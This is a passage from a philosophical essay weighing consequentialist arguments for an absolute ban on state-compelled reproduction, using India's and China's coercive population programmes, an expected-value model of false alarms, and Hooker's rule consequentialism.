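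His remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power "even for the good of the tribe". He deliberately does not limit the rule to cases where seizing power only *seems* beneficial, because people would answer that in their case it really is. In another essay in the same collection, he calls such a rule a guard against one's own cleverness and warns about bets that win once or twice and then lose more than all the earlier gains. A government that overrode rights in two emergencies without disaster might similarly trust its judgement too much in a third.

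Yudkowsky says that this is still consequentialism. He would not apply the rule to a society of AIs that estimated consequences accurately, and he would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI sacrificed one person to save five when it had no other option. He also refuses to use corrupted hardware as an excuse to avoid hard cases, since any society that jails the guilty has to accept that it will also jail some innocent people. He grants that creatures who exaggerated the harm of acts that benefited themselves would need the opposite rule, one in favor of those acts.

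His argument therefore depends on which way people are biased. It applies well to a minister whose powers would grow in an emergency, but less well to a researcher who would gain nothing from compulsion and is simply mistaken. A minister who fears losing an election may also be biased the other way and play down a real danger. A consequentialist needs evidence of how often governments get emergencies wrong, and the population scare of the twentieth century provides some.

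### The population emergency

In 1968 the American biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his bestseller *The Population Bomb* with the words "The battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and doubted that India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. He also thought the United States should have pressed India to sterilise all men with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause".

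Famines in the 1970s killed millions of people, not hundreds of millions, in countries such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s, largely because farmers planted new high-yielding varieties. World population has since grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and the UN's food agency estimates that food supply per person has also risen.

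Governments acted on the fear anyway. In *The political ghosts of eugenics may matter more than the genetic*, Malik (2019) connects the population control movement with earlier eugenics and says that Western governments and charities pressured other countries. In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency after a court annulled her election, and her government used the period to expand sterilisation. Official figures show about 2.7 million operations in the financial year 1975–76 and 8.3 million in 1976–77. Officials had quotas to meet, and some withheld salaries, licences or ration cards from people who refused. The Shah Commission, set up by the next government to investigate abuses, counted 1,774 deaths connected with the operations.

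Gandhi lost the election of March 1977, and sterilisations fell below a million the following year. Most of the people sterilised in 1976–77 were men, but vasectomy never recovered. In India's national health survey of 2019–21, only 0.3% of married women relied on a husband's vasectomy, while about 38% had been sterilised themselves. The economist Pramod Kumar Sur found in a 2021 study that fewer children complete their vaccinations in the states where the sterilisation drive was harshest. Those states may differ in other ways, but this is the kind of damage to trust we would expect from the example of the priest. Fertility fell from about five children per woman in the mid-1970s to two, mostly after the coercion had ended.

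China's one-child policy had a more scientific basis. Song Jian, a missile guidance expert, calculated with colleagues that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each, as in 1975. But fertility was already falling quickly, from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to about 2.8 in 1979, just before the policy began. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many on people who had been pressured into them.

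Chinese officials have said that birth control prevented 400 million births. The sociologist Martin Whyte and the demographers Wang Feng and Cai Yong rejected that figure in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015). They point out that fertility also fell steeply in countries without such a policy, and that most of China's fall came before the policy, although the campaigns of the 1970s were often coercive too. The demographer Daniel Goodkind disagreed in a 2017 article. He compared China with other countries and estimated that its birth restrictions since the early 1970s had reduced its population by 360 to 520 million by 2015. On his higher estimate, the one-child policy accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction.

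If Goodkind is right, China's policy did what its designers wanted, but that does not show that it prevented a catastrophe. China's fertility rate is now about one child per woman, its population has been shrinking since 2022, and its government is urging couples to have more children. India also exceeded its sterilisation targets, but the operations could have done little about a famine expected in the 1970s, because a child born in 1977 would have eaten little by 1980. A government that forced women to carry selected embryos could likewise meet its target for births without making AI any safer.

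In 1994, 179 states at the International Conference on Population and Development in Cairo agreed to a Programme of Action. It says that couples and individuals have a right to decide freely how many children to have, that coercion "has no part to play", and that governments should not impose targets or quotas on family planning staff. It relies instead on contraception, healthcare and education for women. India dropped its national targets in 1996. Average fertility worldwide has continued to fall, from about three children per woman in 1994 to about 2.2.

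The agreement was not binding, and some states ignored it. China took part in the conference but kept its one-child policy for another 21 years. In the late 1990s, Peru's government sterilised more than 200,000 people, mostly poor and indigenous women, many without proper consent. So a consequentialist who wants an absolute rule must also say who would enforce it.

### How often the alarm must be real

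These cases suggest a simple model. Let *r* be the share of alarms that are real, *e* the chance that overriding rights would avert the disaster if the alarm is real, *L* the loss averted, and *H* the harm of overriding rights. Overriding pays only if:

*r* × *e* × *L* > *H*

The harm *H* occurs whether or not the alarm is real, so it is not multiplied by *r*. It includes lost trust and later abuses as well as the suffering of the people compelled.

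Suppose *L* is eight billion lives and *H* is as bad as one million deaths. If a measure has a 0.1% chance of working, the alarm must be real more than 12.5% of the time. If it has a 10% chance, the threshold falls to 0.125%. The last column of the table uses a larger *H*, for a programme on India's scale. Even if only one in ten of India's 11 million operations was forced, and each forced one was as bad as ten deaths, the harm would equal 11 million deaths.

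| Chance that the measure works | Share of alarms that must be real if *H* is 1 million lives | Share if *H* is 10 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Cannot pay | Cannot pay |
| 0.1% | 12.5% | Cannot pay |
| 1% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 0.125% | 1.25% |

With *H* at one million, *r* × *e* must exceed one in 8,000. No realistic history of false alarms could show by itself that this condition fails. If a measure were certain to work, one real alarm in 8,000 would justify it, and it would take about 24,000 false alarms with no real ones to be 95% confident that the true share is lower. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction would meet this condition if forced pregnancies had a one in thirty chance of preventing it.

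The consequentialist case for an absolute rule therefore depends at least as much on low effectiveness as on false alarms. The case is strong against forced pregnancy because nobody has shown that enhanced people would make an AI catastrophe less likely. If they would make it more likely, *e* is negative and the programme could not be justified even if every alarm were real. The case is much weaker against measures such as shutting down a data centre, where *e* is higher and *H* is lower.

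### What the record leaves out

The population scare is an unrepresentative example of past warnings. People remember it because governments did terrible things in response, and a critic looking for false alarms will find it first. An alarm can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Starting in 1987, governments agreed to phase out the gases, and the layer is slowly recovering.

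Ehrlich's defenders can make a similar point about famine. Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat varieties, said in 1970 that they had only given humanity a breathing space and that population growth was still a grave danger. The fear of famine was reasonable enough to motivate work like his. But that work overrode nobody's reproductive rights, so this defence supports a larger *r* without showing that coercion had any chance of success.

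People have also ignored warnings that turned out to be right. In January 1986 engineers advised against launching the shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather because its rubber seals might fail. Managers launched it anyway, and seven astronauts died. Epidemiologists warned for years that governments were unprepared for a pandemic, and the World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. A study that counts only false alarms misses such cases. They show that governments should take warnings seriously, but delaying a launch or stockpiling masks infringes hardly any rights, and governments can take warnings seriously without the power to compel pregnancies.

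Extinction creates a deeper bias, because nobody survives to record it. Imagine a hundred civilisations that each face one alarm about extinction and ignore it. If ten of the alarms are real, ten civilisations die out. Historians in the other ninety will all find that their only such alarm was false, and may conclude that such alarms always are. Humanity's record would look the same whether the true share was 10% or zero, so we cannot use it to estimate *r* for extinction. This bias is no reason to think *r* is high, either.

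### Rule-worship and the exception for disasters

Critics of rules accuse people who follow them of rule-worship, which means keeping a rule even when the result will obviously be disastrous. If a consequentialist values the rule against forced pregnancy only for its good results, keeping it seems irrational when doing so would end the human race.

As a rule consequentialist, the philosopher Brad Hooker holds that an act is wrong if the best set of rules forbids it. He defines the best rules as those that would have the highest expected value for people's well-being, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalised them (quoted in Woollard, 2022, *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*).

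Complicated rules are harder to teach, which favours simple ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complicated set of rules would be worth 5 units more than a simple set once people had accepted it. But the burden of teaching it would be 7 units, compared with 1 for the simple set, so the simple set is better overall by 1. Long lists of exceptions also tempt people to believe that one of them applies. Hooker's theory therefore does not simply require people to break a rule whenever doing so would do slightly more good.

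Hooker's rules include one large exception, which requires people to prevent disasters even if they have to break other rules. As with a sliding threshold, it takes a greater disaster to justify breaking a more important rule. Extinction would surely be a great enough disaster to justify breaking any rule, so the best-known modern version of rule consequentialism does not support an absolute right against forced pregnancy.

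Hooker limits how much people must sacrifice for strangers, but Woollard notes that he allows for extreme self-sacrifice when it is the only way to achieve something like saving a significant proportion of humanity. Even if this exception gave Clara a duty to carry the embryo, rules that also let the state force her to do so would make every woman less secure.

The exception is also vague, like the threshold in threshold deontology. Leonard Kahn imagines that a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John tells a lie, and then reduces the number of victims one by one until it seems too small to count as a disaster. Richard Arneson asks why it would be irrational to follow a rule into disaster but not into a near disaster. Kahn answers that the best rules would set an exact boundary. Woollard disagrees, because it would be hard to teach people that saving *n* victims is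 completely different from saving one fewer. She counts this vagueness in the theory's favour, since ordinary morality is vague in the same way.

A vague exception does little harm when John has to decide whether to lie, but it is more dangerous in a law on forced pregnancy, because it gives more power to the officials who interpret it. Hooker's own method could therefore lead to a general exception for disasters that does not extend to compelled reproduction. Excluding compelled reproduction would not be rule-worship if the expected harm of allowing it, through false alarms and useless programmes, exceeded the expected benefit, but keeping the rule after the evidence had changed would be.

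### Would a very high bar do better?

A state could instead allow compulsion only if the case for it passed a very demanding test. This policy is better than an absolute rule only if the test can distinguish real alarms from false ones. Suppose that 1% of alarms are real, overriding rights causes one million deaths, and a real catastrophe would kill eight billion people. Suppose also that a well-applied test lets through half of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, while a badly applied test lets through half of each. The table gives the average number of lives gained or lost per alarm.

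| Policy | Measure works 1% of the time | Measure works 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Override rights at every alarm | −200,000 | −992,000 |
| High bar, applied well | +345,500 | −50,500 |
| High bar, applied badly | −100,000 | −496,000 |
| Never override rights | 0 | 0 |

The well-applied test is the best policy by a wide margin if the measure works 1% of the time, but if it works only 0.01% of the time, the absolute rule is best however carefully officials apply the test. The figures also leave out the harm an exception could do even if officials never use it. If women avoid clinics because the state might one day invoke the exception, that harm could outweigh even the gain of 345,500 lives.

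The test should therefore examine the proposed remedy as well as the predicted danger. Requiring a fixed minimum of evidence for both would do this, and neither India's sterilisation drive nor China's one-child policy could have met that requirement. No programme of enhanced births could meet it now either, so the requirement and an absolute rule would lead to the same decision today. They would differ only if much better evidence appeared.

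Israel has tried to combine the two approaches for interrogation. In 1999 its Supreme Court ruled that the security service had no authority to use physical pressure on suspects, but left open whether an interrogator who did so to stop an imminent attack could plead necessity if prosecuted. This type of rule can work for an act that one person commits in an hour, but not for forced pregnancies, which need clinics, budgets and thousands of staff over many years. No official could carry out such a programme first and plead necessity afterwards, so a legal ban without exceptions would in practice prevent it.

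A consequentialist has good reason to support a constitutional ban on compelled reproduction that has no exception for emergencies and can be changed only through a slow process requiring a large majority. Judges and ministers would have to treat the right as absolute, but legislators could still reconsider it if someone produced strong evidence that compulsion would work. The lack of an exception would matter most in an emergency that left no time to change the law, but enhanced children would grow up too late to help in one.
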